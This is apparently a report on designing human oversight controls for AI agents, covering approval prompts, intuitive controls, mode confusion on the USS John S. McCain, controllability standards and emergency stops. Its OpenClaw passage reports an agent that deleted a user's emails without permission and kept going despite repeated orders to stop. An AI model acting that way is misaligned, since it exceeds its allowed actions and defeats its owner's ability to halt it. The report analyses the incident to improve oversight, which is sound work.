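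More information takes longer to review, and it seems to make people somewhat more reluctant to approve anything. Approval of legitimate actions fell from 91.7% with the short description to 85.8% with the consequence screen. At 200 prompts a day, that drop would mean about 12 more needless refusals, each of which holds up the agent. The screen is easier to justify for the few requests that could do lasting harm.

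An organisation could combine these remedies by having a reviewer spend three minutes on each of five plans a day and one minute on each of ten high-risk requests, with full information for each request. This would take 25 minutes a day, less than half the time that 200 short prompts take. Nobody would individually check the other 190 actions, so the organisation would need to restrict the agent enough that a mistake in any of them is easy to undo.

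## Intuitiveness: whether a control does what its user expects

An overseer can notice an error in time and still fail to correct it because a control does something they didn't expect. Suppose a caseworker presses "Hold" on a refusal letter, expecting it to stay in the office until someone releases it, but the software only delays it until the next day's post. The designers may well have called this button intuitive, a word researchers have tried to define more precisely.

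### What intuitive use means

In *Intuitive Use of User Interfaces* (2007), Naumann, Hurtienne and colleagues give the definition used by IUUI, a German research group. Under this definition, a system is intuitively usable for a certain task when a particular user can interact with it effectively by unconsciously applying previous knowledge. The group therefore avoids calling a product intuitive, because the claim, like a claim of usability in ISO 9241-11, makes sense only for a specified user and task.

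The definition also requires the interaction to succeed. The caseworker who pressed "Hold" applied previous knowledge without stopping to think, but got the wrong result, so the use was not intuitive. It would still have felt intuitive, which makes such mistakes hard for the overseer to notice.

Blackler (2006), in a doctoral thesis on how people operate unfamiliar devices, attributes intuitive interaction to knowledge from other products and experiences. In her experiments, people completed tasks faster if they had already used products with similar features. Jef Raskin, who started Apple's Macintosh project, had argued in a 1994 article that "intuitive" means familiar. A computer mouse seems obvious only to people who have seen someone use one. Raskin concluded that a much better interface will seem unintuitive at first because it has to be different.

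Almost everyone shares some knowledge, however. Naumann and colleagues arrange previous knowledge on a scale from inborn reflexes, through what children learn by moving about in the world, to cultural conventions and then professional expertise. Hurtienne's work draws on basic patterns from physical experience, such as up and down, and the metaphors people build on them. A control that increases speed when pushed up relies on this kind of knowledge, while the label "Gang throttles" relies on a sailor's expertise.

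Naumann and colleagues expect people under stress or a heavy workload to fall back on the more basic kinds of knowledge. They base this on learning theory and do not test it. If they are right, an emergency control should not depend on a technical term or on something the overseer learned in a single training session.

Intuitive use is easily confused with ease of learning, simplicity, satisfaction and speed. People can learn a control quickly and still need someone to explain it the first time. An interface with one unlabelled button is simple, but a newcomer cannot tell what the button does. Users may be satisfied with a screen because they like how it looks, even if it does not do what they expect. Naumann and colleagues count an operation as intuitive if it requires little thought, even if another method is faster.

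Researchers can measure intuitive use by recording people at work and judging whether they acted without visible reasoning, but this takes a lot of time. The QUESI questionnaire is quicker. It asks people about mental effort, reaching their goals, learning, familiarity and errors, but it can only detect errors they know about. For an oversight control, testers should also ask people, before they press it, what they expect it to do. If eight in ten caseworkers expect "Hold" to last until someone releases the letter, and it doesn't, a high questionnaire score would conceal a serious fault.

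### The interaction principles of ISO 9241-110

The standard ISO 9241-110, last revised in 2020, gives seven principles for how interactive systems should behave. None of them is named "intuitiveness". The questions in this table apply the principles to the "Hold" button.

| Principle | Question about the "Hold" button |
|---|---|
| Suitability for the user's tasks | Does holding a letter help the caseworker to correct a wrong refusal? |
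| Self-descriptiveness | Does the screen show how long the hold lasts? |
| Conformity with user expectations | Does "Hold" mean what it means in the caseworker's other software? |
| Learnability | Can a new caseworker find out what it does without risk to an applicant? |
| Controllability | Can the caseworker extend the hold or release the letter? |
| Use error robustness | What happens if the caseworker holds the wrong letter? |
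| User engagement | Does the screen encourage the caseworker to keep using the function? |

Conformity with user expectations comes closest to intuitive use, because it means that people can use a control correctly from what they already know. Self-descriptiveness helps when that knowledge is not enough. A label such as "Hold until tomorrow, 9:00" would have prevented the caseworker's mistake, even though it departs from the usual meaning of "Hold". Learnability concerns people who still do not know what to do, and what they learn becomes prior knowledge the next time they use the control.

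Naumann and colleagues cite a survey of experts that supports much of this. It produced seven criteria for intuitive interaction, five of which fell under the principles of suitability for the task, conformity with expectations and self-descriptiveness in an earlier edition of ISO's list. Blackler similarly advises designers to use familiar symbols for familiar functions, show clearly what less familiar functions will do, and keep the parts of a design consistent with each other.

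### Mode confusion

A control can do what its user expects in one situation but not in another. This can happen when a system has modes, which are states that determine what the user's actions do. With caps lock on, for instance, the letter keys type capitals. Mode confusion occurs when a person acts as if the system were in another mode.

In aviation, a control that doesn't do what its user expects can be fatal. In April 1994, an Airbus A300-600 crashed at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 people. According to *The Interfaces Between Flightcrews and Modern Flight Deck Systems* (1996), a US Federal Aviation Administration report, conflicting actions by the crew and the autopilot contributed to the crash. The first officer had accidentally selected the mode for abandoning a landing. The crew pushed the nose down to reach the runway while the autopilot was acting to raise it.

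Drivers can make the same kind of mistake about whether a car is steering itself. With a coding agent, the risky mistake is believing that it will ask before running a command when someone has switched it to a mode in which it doesn't. The overseer types requests the same way in both modes, and the screen may look almost the same.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

On 21 August 2017 the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker near Singapore. The collision killed ten sailors and injured 48. The crew believed they had lost steering, but the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) that it was available throughout. The system was not AI, but like an overseer of AI, the sailors had to work out what a computerised system was doing and intervene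 within minutes.

Miller, Rose and colleagues, who reconstructed the accident for the news organisation ProPublica, report that a year before the accident technicians had replaced the ship's traditional controls with a touchscreen system that let sailors steer and set the speed from several stations. In the system's normal, computer-assisted mode, steering moved to another station only after sailors at both stations had acknowledged the transfer. In backup manual mode, any station could take over the steering without the other's agreement. The designers allowed this because an attack might destroy the bridge, and sailors elsewhere would then have to steer without waiting for a reply.

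The captain, Alfredo Sanchez, often used the backup mode. He distrusted the system, which had raised 63 alerts that month, most of them about steering. *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a summary of the investigations, reports that he also believed the backup mode gave a more direct connection to the steering. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, the Navy's own review gave another reason for avoiding the normal mode, which was that the display was "so dense that it was unusable". The cluttered display and repeated alerts thus encouraged crews to use a mode that lacked the safeguard against accidental transfers.

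Shortly before 5:20 a.m., Sanchez saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage steering and speed together. He ordered a sailor at the neighbouring station, the lee helm, to take over the speed. During the transfer, someone also moved the steering to the lee helm, probably using the controls at that station. All three sailors involved denied doing so.

The helmsman turned the wheel and nothing happened, so he called out a loss of steering. His screen showed which station had control, but in a small box with green text only slightly larger than ordinary print. The ship began to drift left because it needed rudder to the right to stay on course, and nobody was applying any.

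The sailors then transferred the speed controls, which they had to do separately for each of the two propeller shafts. This uncoupled the throttles, so each slider changed the speed of only one shaft. When an officer ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft, and the ship turned left faster. He remembered ticking the "Gang" box, which joins the two throttles, but investigators found that they had stayed separate.

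At least four of the crew's beliefs about the controls were wrong:

| What crew members believed | What was true |
|---|---|
| The steering had failed | It worked, but from the lee helm |
| The steering was still in backup manual mode | The mode had changed when the steering moved |
| The red emergency button on the bridge would send the steering to the stern | It gives the steering to the station where someone presses it |
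| The two throttles moved together | Each one controlled a single shaft |

Pressing the red button was the first step of the McCain's procedure for a loss of steering, but the helmsman thought it would send control to the stern. The officer in charge of the watch told him to skip that step because she believed the ship was already in backup manual mode. In fact, both the station in control and the steering mode had changed at 5:20:39, according to Professional Mariner's *NTSB faults Navy oversight, training in fatal McCain collision*. The NTSB's findings, reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker, concluded that pressing the button on the bridge at that point would have restored control and probably prevented the collision.

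This misunderstanding is easy to make. *The U.S. Navy's $100 Million Checkbox* (2019), a blogger's detailed critique of the ship's interface, also concludes that the button was useless because the ship was already in manual mode.

More than two minutes into the emergency, sailors at the stern pressed their own red button and gained control. Seconds later someone on the bridge, intending to help, pressed the button there and took the steering back. The stern regained it at 5:23:27, and the ships collided 31 seconds later.

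### Was it the design or the training?

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight of the ship, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It also found that the touchscreen design "increased the likelihood of the operator errors", but did not include this in its statement of probable cause.

The evidence of poor training is strong. The chief petty officer responsible for training the sailors told a court that he had received only 30 minutes to an hour of instruction on the system. The ship's written procedures did not explain how to move steering from one bridge station to another, and the technical manual did not explain what the "ganged" indicator meant. The 14 people on bridge watch had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24. Other destroyers had used the system for years without a major accident.

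But much of the missing training concerned things that the screen could have made obvious, such as who was steering. Human factors researchers can distinguish a weak crew from a weak design by putting other people in the same situation. In testimony to a US House of Representatives committee, Endsley cited a recreation of an aviation accident involving automation in which ten of 12 pilots made the same error as the original crew. Without a similar test of the McCain's controls, we cannot say how many well-rested and well-trained crews would have made the same mistakes.

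Training and intuitive design both ensure that a person's knowledge matches the control. Training works best for actions that people repeat until they no longer have to think about them. Sailors rarely press an emergency button, so it should require as little special knowledge as possible. A label reading "Take steering here" would at least have contradicted what the crew believed.

### The standard the NTSB cited and what the Navy changed

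Only one of the NTSB's seven recommendations directly concerned interface design. It was for the Navy to apply the design principles in ASTM F1166, a standard for human engineering in ships, when modernising complex controls. Until then, the Navy had not required builders to follow any particular specification for bridge design, according to the admiral in charge of shipbuilding programmes, quoted in *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (USNI News, 2019).

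The standard might not have caught the problem with the throttles. *The U.S. Navy's $100 Million Checkbox* quotes the standard's clause on check boxes, which requires two states, selected and unselected, and consistent labels. The "Gang" box could meet that clause and still leave a sailor unaware that the throttles had separated. The blogger goes too far in concluding that following the standard would not have prevented the accident, because the standard runs to 228 pages and the argument rests mainly on its clauses about check boxes and touchscreens. But a clause about the form of a control cannot replace a test of whether people understand it. The Navy's review of the accident similarly advised against modernising such controls at all if thorough human factors assessment and testing on land were too expensive or slow.

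The Navy first issued instructions. It warned destroyer crews that the system's flexibility could cause them to transfer control by accident or lose track of who had it. It also required captains to assign steering and speed to separate sailors, the arrangement Sanchez had ordered, and later to certify that their crews could transfer control correctly.

In 2019 the Navy decided to bring back physical throttles. Sailors had overwhelmingly preferred them in a survey, but that is evidence of satisfaction and does not show that they would make fewer errors. A better argument, from the NTSB report quoted in Task & Purpose, is that physical throttles give the operator "immediate and tactile feedback". A sailor who pulls back one lever can feel that the other has stayed where it was. This feedback may matter more than another display. NTSB investigators who visited a similar destroyer found that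 the propeller readings were visible from almost anywhere on the bridge, yet nobody on the McCain noticed the mismatch for more than a minute.

Physical throttles do not address unnoticed transfers of steering, and installing them has taken years. In May 2023, nearly six years after the accident, sailors from another destroyer, the Fitzgerald, were still training on land for a version not yet installed on their ship, as Sullivan (2023) reports in *NSWCPD Hosts Steering and Propulsion Control System Physical Throttle Training Summit*.

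### Giving an AI system orders in plain language

Plain-language commands seem to avoid the problem of obscure controls. A sailor who could type "slow both engines" would not need to know what "Gang" means. People have used language since early childhood, so by Naumann and colleagues' reasoning they should still be able to use it under stress. Many AI agents now take instructions in plain language, including instructions meant to limit or correct them.

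A text box is familiar but not very self-descriptive, because it accepts any sentence and doesn't show what the system can do. Suppose a caseworker tells an AI assistant, "Withdraw yesterday's refusals." The software may be able to change the decisions in its records but not recall a letter or restart a payment. A menu would show this limit through a missing or greyed-out "Recall letter" command, but in a conversation the caseworker finds out only if the assistant mentions it.

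The caseworker also can't see how the assistant has interpreted the request. "Yesterday's refusals" could mean those the model recommended yesterday or those the office posted yesterday, and a reply such as "Done, I've withdrawn them" fits either meaning. Even people who instruct agents for a living run into this problem. Most developers in Wu and colleagues' survey gave a misunderstood task or a wrong direction as a reason for intervening.

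The conversation also doesn't show whether an instruction is binding. If the caseworker types "Don't send anything without asking me", the software might turn this into a lock on outgoing mail. More often, the sentence becomes part of the text that the model takes into account, and the model may later give it too little weight or lose it from a long session. The reply "Understood, I'll ask first" can look the same either way. In one incident, the AI agent OpenClaw kept deleting a user's email after she had typed orders to stop.

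Plain-language instructions can also produce mode confusion. Depending on the product and its settings, a message typed while an agent is working may interrupt it immediately or wait until it finishes its current step. If the message waits, "Don't delete those files" may arrive after the agent has deleted them.

Two user studies from 2026 offer some evidence on possible remedies. Hossain and colleagues' results support keeping the user's original instructions in view, but their fuller prompts added several kinds of information at once, so the effect of the instructions alone is unknown. Yan's "allow", "ask" and "never" settings made every option visible, yet people who used them blocked less of the agent's overreach, so clear options alone evidently don't produce good oversight. Neither study compared typed orders with buttons for correcting an agent, so they don't show whether typed orders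 work better or worse, or by how much.

Fixed controls have a weakness too, because their designers have to anticipate what an overseer will want. No menu is likely to offer "hold refusals where the income record is older than March". An interface could accept that sentence and translate it into a rule for the caseworker to confirm:

- Hold: refusal letters based on an income record dated before 1 March
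- Letters this affects now: 14
- Matching letters already posted, which the system cannot recall: 3
- In force until: a caseworker removes the rule

This display shows what the software understood and what it can't do. If ordinary software then enforces the rule, the hold no longer depends on how the model interprets the conversation. The rule should also stay visible after the conversation moves on, so that the next caseworker knows about it.

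Stopping needs a fixed control as well. "Stop" is probably the first word a worried person will type, so software could treat a message containing only that word as a press of the stop button. It cannot do this for every message containing the word, since "stop counting the child's savings as income" is a correction to the work, not an order to halt it.

### Whose expectations count

*A Practical, Operational Definition of "Intuitive" Industrial Design* observes that designers often assume an interface that makes sense to them will make sense to the user. The engineers who build an AI system know its modes and limits, so they are poor judges of what an overseer will expect from it.

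Experienced overseers can be just as hard to predict if they learned on a different system. Two of the three sailors in the McCain's transfer had come from the cruiser Antietam, which did not have the touchscreen system. *HRO 9k Collision at Sea* reports that one of them got the captain's signature on his qualification card the day he arrived. It is unclear whether habits from the cruiser caused any particular mistake, but the two sailors' qualifications overstated what they knew about the McCain's controls.

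The same thing could easily happen in a welfare office. "Reject" might mean rejecting the AI's advice in one municipality's software and rejecting the application in another's. A caseworker who moves between them could refuse a benefit while trying to grant it, and would click the wrong button faster after long experience with the old system. Labels such as "Overrule advice" and "Refuse application" would remove the ambiguity for both new and experienced staff.

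The Navy has tried to make its ships more alike. USNI News reports that its chief engineer told a conference in 2019 that sailors should not have to hunt for the ship's heading whenever they move to a different screen. But standardising controls means that some crews have to relearn them. In 2025 the Navy introduced common control software on a destroyer for the first time. *First Group of DDG-51 Arleigh Burke-class Guided-Missile Destroyer Sailors* (Ell, 2025) reports that the leader of the training team acknowledged that the software's look and feel differed from what crews were used to. The crew practised beforehand on a replica bridge where instructors could simulate faults. Organisations that replace an oversight interface could also offer practice on a replica, since their most experienced overseers will have the most habits to unlearn.

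Overseers with disabilities bring different knowledge and need different cues. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, argue that a diverse group of reviewers cannot oversee AI output without accessibility and plain language. Their system uses AI to write medication instructions for patients, including people with low vision or cognitive disabilities. When automatic checks find a problem, such as text that is hard to read or contradicts the recorded dose, the system sends the text to human reviewers. Domain experts, accessibility specialists and end users all take part in the review. The paper describes a design but reports no user study, so it offers no evidence that these reviewers catch more errors.

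The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to comply with the EU's accessibility directives. Jerry and colleagues cite more detailed criteria, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG 2.2). Under these criteria, an interface should not signal a warning by colour alone, because a colour-blind overseer could miss it. Every function should work from a keyboard, and controls that normally require dragging, such as sliders, need an alternative to it. The code also has to identify each control. Blackler found that a feature's appearance strongly affects intuitive use, but a blind overseer recognises a check box by what a screen reader announces. If the programmer has only drawn a box on the screen, the screen reader may announce nothing.

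Under WCAG, people should generally be able to turn off, adjust or extend a time limit, except when it is part of a real-time event or essential to the activity. A provider might claim such an exception for an AI system that acts unless someone objects within 30 seconds. An overseer who needs 40 seconds to hear the details through a screen reader could not object in time, although a sighted colleague who reads them in 15 seconds could. The provider could allow more time or, where delay does little harm, make the system wait for approval.

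## Stopping, overriding and reversing an AI system in time

An overseer can find, understand and correctly use the right control and still be too late. ISO/IEC 25059, a standard that lists the qualities people can ask of an AI system, therefore includes timing in two of its definitions. The draft second edition, *Quality models for AI systems* (2025), defines user controllability as how far a user can appropriately intervene in the system's functioning in a timely manner, and intervenability as how far an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard.

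### User controllability and intervenability

User controllability lets a person change what an AI system does even when nothing dangerous is happening, as when a caseworker postpones a batch of benefit decisions because new rates apply from Monday. Intervenability lets a person step in to prevent harm, as when a technician halts the same model because it has started refusing every applicant born abroad. A system can have one without the other. For example, caseworkers may be able to change any single letter while nobody in the office can halt the overnight batch.

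The first edition of ISO/IEC 25059, from 2023, listed user controllability under usability. The draft lists it under interaction capability, the new name for usability in the general software quality model that the standard builds on. User controllability fits in this category, which also includes learnability, operability and protection against user errors, because all of these concern how well a person can work with the system through its interface.

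Intervenability comes under security, next to confidentiality, integrity and resistance, probably because an operator's power to intervene is a form of protection. Intervention has to work even when the system is malfunctioning or an intruder has taken control of it, so a tester can't judge intervenability from the interface alone. The draft's safety category, which includes "fail safe" and "hazard warning", seems an equally natural place for it. The general model gained that category only in 2023, so the placement under security may partly come from an older list.

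The classification could affect who tests the controls. Usability testers will probably check whether the technician can find and understand the halt command, while security testers will check whether it still works during an attack. An organisation that uses only one of these teams could miss faults the other would have found. The international ballot on the draft closed in March 2026, and the European edition is due in July 2027.

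### What makes a system controllable

The technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (ISO/IEC TS 8200, 2024) deals with the functions behind the interface. It treats controllability as a technical prerequisite of human oversight. To be controllable, a system must be able to show its state to its controller, and it must accept and execute the controller's instructions to change state.

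An AI agent that tidies someone's inbox might have the states "reading", "waiting for approval", "deleting" and "stopped". The owner could find out the state by asking for it, receiving a notification, or watching messages disappear. The specification counts all three as observation, but an owner who relies on watching learns of a deletion only after it has happened.

ISO/IEC also recommends that each state last long enough for people to test it and act on it. If the agent deletes a message a few milliseconds after choosing it, the owner has no chance to intervene, however good the display is.

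A control point is a part of the interface where someone can apply a control, such as a software function or a physical switch. Stopping the inbox agent may require one control point to end its main program, another to end the background jobs it has started, and a third to cancel the emails it has scheduled for tomorrow. The specification calls the set of control points for a given purpose the span of control. A stop button that ends only the main program has too small a span of control.

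The cost of control is the resources someone spends on it, including time and energy, plus its effects on the surroundings. Stopping the inbox agent takes a few seconds and leaves the inbox half sorted. Stopping a factory line can lose a day's production.

A safe state neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. A system can be in a safe state without working correctly. ISO/IEC gives the example of a credit system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicts that the applicant won't repay. The system has failed to operate as specified, but ISO/IEC does not treat this as an unsafe state. The applicant might disagree, since losing the loan is surely an unwanted consequence for them. Designers therefore have to decide whose consequences count before they can specify a safe state, and for a benefits system they have to include the consequences of a wrongful refusal.

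Uncertain states count as unsafe under the specification. If the owner presses "Stop" and the screen doesn't confirm that the agent has stopped, the owner should assume it is still running.

The out-of-control state is an unsafe state in which the system cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions. Its causes include lost communication, defects, resource shortages and security problems. A stop command sent through an overloaded server may fail because of the same overload that made the agent misbehave. The owner then needs a control outside the agent, such as withdrawing its access to the mail account or switching off the computer. ISO/IEC also warns that designers can't identify every state of a deep learning system in advance, which is another reason to have a stop that works whatever the system is doing.

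### Disregarding, overriding, reversing, pausing and stopping

People often use "stop" for several different interventions. With the inbox agent, they would work as follows.

| Intervention | What the owner does | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Ignores a suggestion to delete a message | The agent may make the same suggestion tomorrow |
| Override | Files a message under "Tax" after the agent filed it as junk | Other messages may be in the wrong folder |
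| Reverse | Restores the messages that the agent deleted this morning | The agent may delete them again if it is still running |
| Pause | Holds the agent while reading its plan, then lets it continue | The plan stays the same unless the owner changes it |
| Stop | Ends the task, which resumes only if someone restarts it | Everything the agent has already done stays done |

Suppose an AI agent emails a confidential salary list to a supplier. Stopping the agent prevents a second email but doesn't undo the first. The owner can ask the supplier to delete the list, but anyone who has read it already knows the salaries. ISO/IEC advises developers to consider such irreversible side effects carefully, particularly in fields such as manufacturing.

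Many actions can be reversed only for a limited time. A mail service may keep deleted messages in a trash folder for 30 days, and a bank may be able to recall a payment until it settles. An interface could show the deadline for reversing each action next to it, so that an overseer with ten mistakes to correct knows which to reverse first. It should also make clear that the overseer should stop the agent before reversing its actions, because a running agent can repeat its mistakes as fast as the overseer corrects them.

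### The time condition

An intervention prevents a harm only if all its steps together take less time than the harm does:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to reach the control + time to halt < time until the harm

Suppose the inbox agent starts deleting messages it should keep, at a rate of two a second. The owner takes:

- 12 seconds to notice that messages are disappearing
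- 8 seconds to understand that the agent is deleting them
- 3 seconds to decide to stop it
- 6 seconds to find the control and press it

The agent then takes 2 more seconds to halt. It deletes 62 messages over the full 31 seconds. If the owner could tolerate losing at most 20 messages, the whole intervention could take no more than 10 seconds.

A better stop button is an obvious improvement, but other changes save more messages in this example.

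| Change | Total time | Messages lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 s | 62 |
| A button that takes 1 second to reach and works instantly | 24 s | 48 |
| An alert that cuts noticing and understanding from 20 seconds to 7 | 18 s | 36 |
| A limit of one deletion every 5 seconds | 31 s | about 6 |
| A 60-second delay before any deletion takes effect | 31 s | 0 |

The figure for the speed limit is optimistic, because an owner may take longer to notice messages that disappear slowly. If noticing took 60 seconds instead of 12, the agent would delete about 16 messages, still far fewer than 62. The delay works only if someone is watching. If the agent starts at midnight and the owner doesn't look at the inbox until seven, the owner can still recover the messages from a trash folder that keeps them for 30 days.

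Some harms take only a single action. An agent can email the salary list in less than a second, so no overseer can notice and stop it in time. The designer has to require approval beforehand or hold outgoing mail for a few minutes. The draft European standard has a clause on situations where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, which presumably covers cases like this.

An average intervention time can hide the fact that some overseers act too late. If half the overseers take 20 seconds and the other half take 42, the average is 31. A harm that takes 35 seconds to occur would seem preventable, but half the overseers would be too late to stop it. A provider should therefore report how many overseers intervene in time, as well as their average time.

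The time to halt a system includes the time that the physical process it controls takes to respond. On the USS John S. McCain, sailors at the stern regained the steering about half a minute before the collision, too late to turn the ship away. Cars and processes run from control rooms have similar delays, so a screen that shows "Stopped" as soon as someone presses the button can mislead the overseer.

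### The OpenClaw inbox incident

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team, lost control of an AI agent in her inbox, Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on a Mac mini in her home. She had tried it on a test inbox for weeks without trouble.

She then gave it access to her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until she said so. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog, the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which software condenses the earlier part of a long session to fit the model's limit on text. Yue said the condensed version no longer contained her instruction.

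The agent began running commands to move old messages to the trash. Yue was following the conversation on her phone, and her screenshot shows four messages:

- 6:00 p.m.: she asked what was going on and what the agent was doing
- 6:01 p.m.: "Do not do that"
- 6:02 p.m.: "Stop don't do anything"
- 6:03 p.m.: "STOP OPENCLAW"

The commands continued, one with a comment about looping "until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and shut the agent down. She later told it that she couldn't stop it until she had "killed all the processes on the host", according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026). By then it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports. Mail services usually let people restore trashed messages for a while, so she may have been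 able to recover many of them.

Yue's explanation was that compaction had removed her instruction. When she asked the agent afterwards whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. This reply doesn't disprove her explanation, because her question repeated the instruction and the agent could have answered from that alone. An agent's own account of why it failed is weak evidence, so investigators need the session logs. The only public evidence of the incident is Yue's posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer (2026) raised the possibility that the incident never happened.

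If her account is accurate, Yue quickly noticed the problem and decided to intervene, and most of the delay came from reaching a control that worked. Two to four minutes passed between her first question and her last typed order, and she still had to get to the computer after that.

OpenClaw apparently had a stop command that Yue could have used from her phone. PC Gamer quotes a reply to her post explaining that the single word "stop" aborts whatever the agent is doing, and that users should repeat it if several tasks are waiting. Yue's orders contained the word, but never by itself. The agent was therefore probably not in an out-of-control state as ISO/IEC defines it, because it could have executed the right instruction. User controllability was still poor, because a specialist in AI safety couldn't find the working control point in an emergency.

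The developers soon added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that stop the agent, along with stop words in other languages, in test version 2026.2.24 (OpenClaw, 2026). The software now also accepts punctuation after the phrase, but the message still may not contain anything else. "Stop don't do anything" is not among the phrases listed, and a frightened person can easily type something the developers have not thought of. A permanent stop button next to the text box would avoid the problem.

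### What an emergency stop on a machine has to do

Makers of industrial machinery have long worked on the same problem. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machines, is a useful comparison, although it does not apply to an email agent.

| What ISO 13850 requires of an emergency stop | What Yue had |
|---|---|
| A single human action triggers it | One word would have worked, but only by itself, and perhaps more than once |
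| It is available at all times and takes priority over every other function | Three typed orders to stop did not interrupt the deletions |
| People can reach it easily from each operator's station, unless a risk assessment shows that a station doesn't need one | The shutdown that worked was at the Mac mini, not on the phone she was using |
| The control is red, on a yellow background where possible | The stop command shared a text box with ordinary conversation |

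ISO 13850 also requires the stop to remain in force until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset itself must not restart the machine. For an agent, this would mean that a waiting task or scheduled job can't restart the deletions after the owner has pressed stop.

The standard treats an emergency stop as a supplement to other protection, so a factory can't leave a blade unguarded just because there is a stop button nearby. Similarly, someone whose AI agent manages their inbox would be safer if the mail service stopped the agent from deleting more than, say, 20 messages without approval. This limit would hold even if the agent lost its instructions.

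An order to stop isn't guaranteed priority when it passes through a language model, but developers can train models to comply. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Such a rule would help with orders that the model has to interpret, and with models that can interfere with their own controls. The stop function itself is safer if ordinary software ends the processes without going through the model, because stopping then doesn't depend on whether the training worked.

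### The Pentagon's rules for autonomous weapons

Weapons are an extreme case of the time condition because nobody can reverse a strike. Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human input. Its definition of these weapons, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes those that an operator supervises and can override.

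The 2023 version requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, that gives transparent feedback on the system's status, and that provides clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions. The requirements for feedback and deactivation closely match ISO/IEC's two conditions for controllability.

OpenClaw would have done reasonably well on feedback, since Yue could see the commands on her phone, but badly on deactivation, because the procedure was not clear to her. Operators covered by the directive can be trained, but anyone can install an email agent without training. For a product like that, the single obvious action that ISO 13850 requires is a better model than a procedure people have to learn.

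The directive also sets a time condition but gives no number. It describes an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operator can intervene and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must end it or ask the operator for further input. This default is valuable because it doesn't depend on how quickly the operator reacts. An inbox agent could have a similar rule to stop and ask whenever compaction has shortened its instructions.

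These requirements may already be out of date. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026). The deadline was therefore 3 September. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* still described the update as pending.

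### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping a system abruptly can itself cause harm, as in the earlier example of the insulin pump. A crew that switches off its ship's missile defence during an attack makes the ship more vulnerable. If a payment program stops after taking a customer's money from one account but before adding it to another, the money is missing from both. On this view, a prominent stop button makes it easy for a worried overseer to cause this kind of harm.

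The objection applies to systems with only one, crude way of stopping. ISO 13850 addresses it by allowing two kinds of emergency stop. The first immediately cuts power to the machine's moving parts, while the second keeps the power on until they have come to a controlled halt. A robot arm that might drop a heavy load if it lost power needs the second kind. The manufacturer chooses between them in a risk assessment, long before any emergency.

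Software can have the same two kinds of stop. An immediate stop kills the process, which is what Yue did at her Mac mini. A controlled stop lets the agent finish its current step and then ends the task. This is safe only if each step is what ISO/IEC calls an atomic operation, which the system performs either completely or not at all. If the payment program treats a whole transfer as one atomic operation, an overseer can stop it between transfers without anyone losing money.

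A controlled stop takes longer than an immediate one because the AI finishes its current step first, but small steps make it nearly as fast. An inbox agent that deletes one message at a time will delete at most one more after the stop command. If it deletes in batches of 500, the owner could lose up to 500 messages while it finishes the batch.

Some systems cannot safely just stop. An aircraft in flight has to keep flying, and a car that halts in a motorway lane is in danger. For such systems, a stop command has to start something else, such as a simple backup program or a handover to a person. The AI Act's wording allows for this because it describes a "stop" button that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The safe state needs to be designed and tested because a sudden stop can be dangerous, but that danger does not justify leaving the overseer without a stop control.

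### Intervening without shutting the system down

In *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, Herrmann (2026) argues that people avoid emergency stops because they interrupt the process and restarting is slow. Instead, people tend to let the process run or find workarounds. He proposes intervention interfaces, which let people change what an automated system does for a limited time or in a single case while the system stays active in the background.

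One of his examples is the emergency brake assistant in trucks. It sometimes brakes needlessly when a car joins the motorway just ahead, so some drivers switch it off at junctions and forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a set time. The assistant would then switch itself back on and notify the driver.

Herrmann arranges interventions in six levels, according to how much mental effort they take. The welfare-office examples in this table are additions to his.

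| Level | Herrmann's example | In a welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Interrupt and resume | Hold one order of goods until a storm has passed | Hold one refusal until a new payslip arrives |
| 2. Take over or change the result | Drive manually past a construction site | Change the decision in one case |
| 3. Change data, thresholds or rules for now | Reduce the speed through a scenic landscape | Use a different income threshold for one case |
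| 4. Change something to see what happens | Avoid a route to find out whether transport gets faster | Check whether a newer income record would change the advice |
| 5. Change how the system acts in a future period | Reduce garden watering for several days | Hold all refusals based on old records next week |
| 6. Change several connected processes | Delay several appliances until the sun is back | Hold a family's housing and income decisions together |

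Interventions at the higher levels require more planning, so they are probably unsuitable in an emergency. An overseer with ten seconds can press "Hold" but can't work out how a new threshold will affect three related decisions. Designers could give the first level a permanent button and put the others in a menu. Herrmann derived the levels from a psychological theory of how people plan actions, but hasn't tested whether the effort rises with each level.

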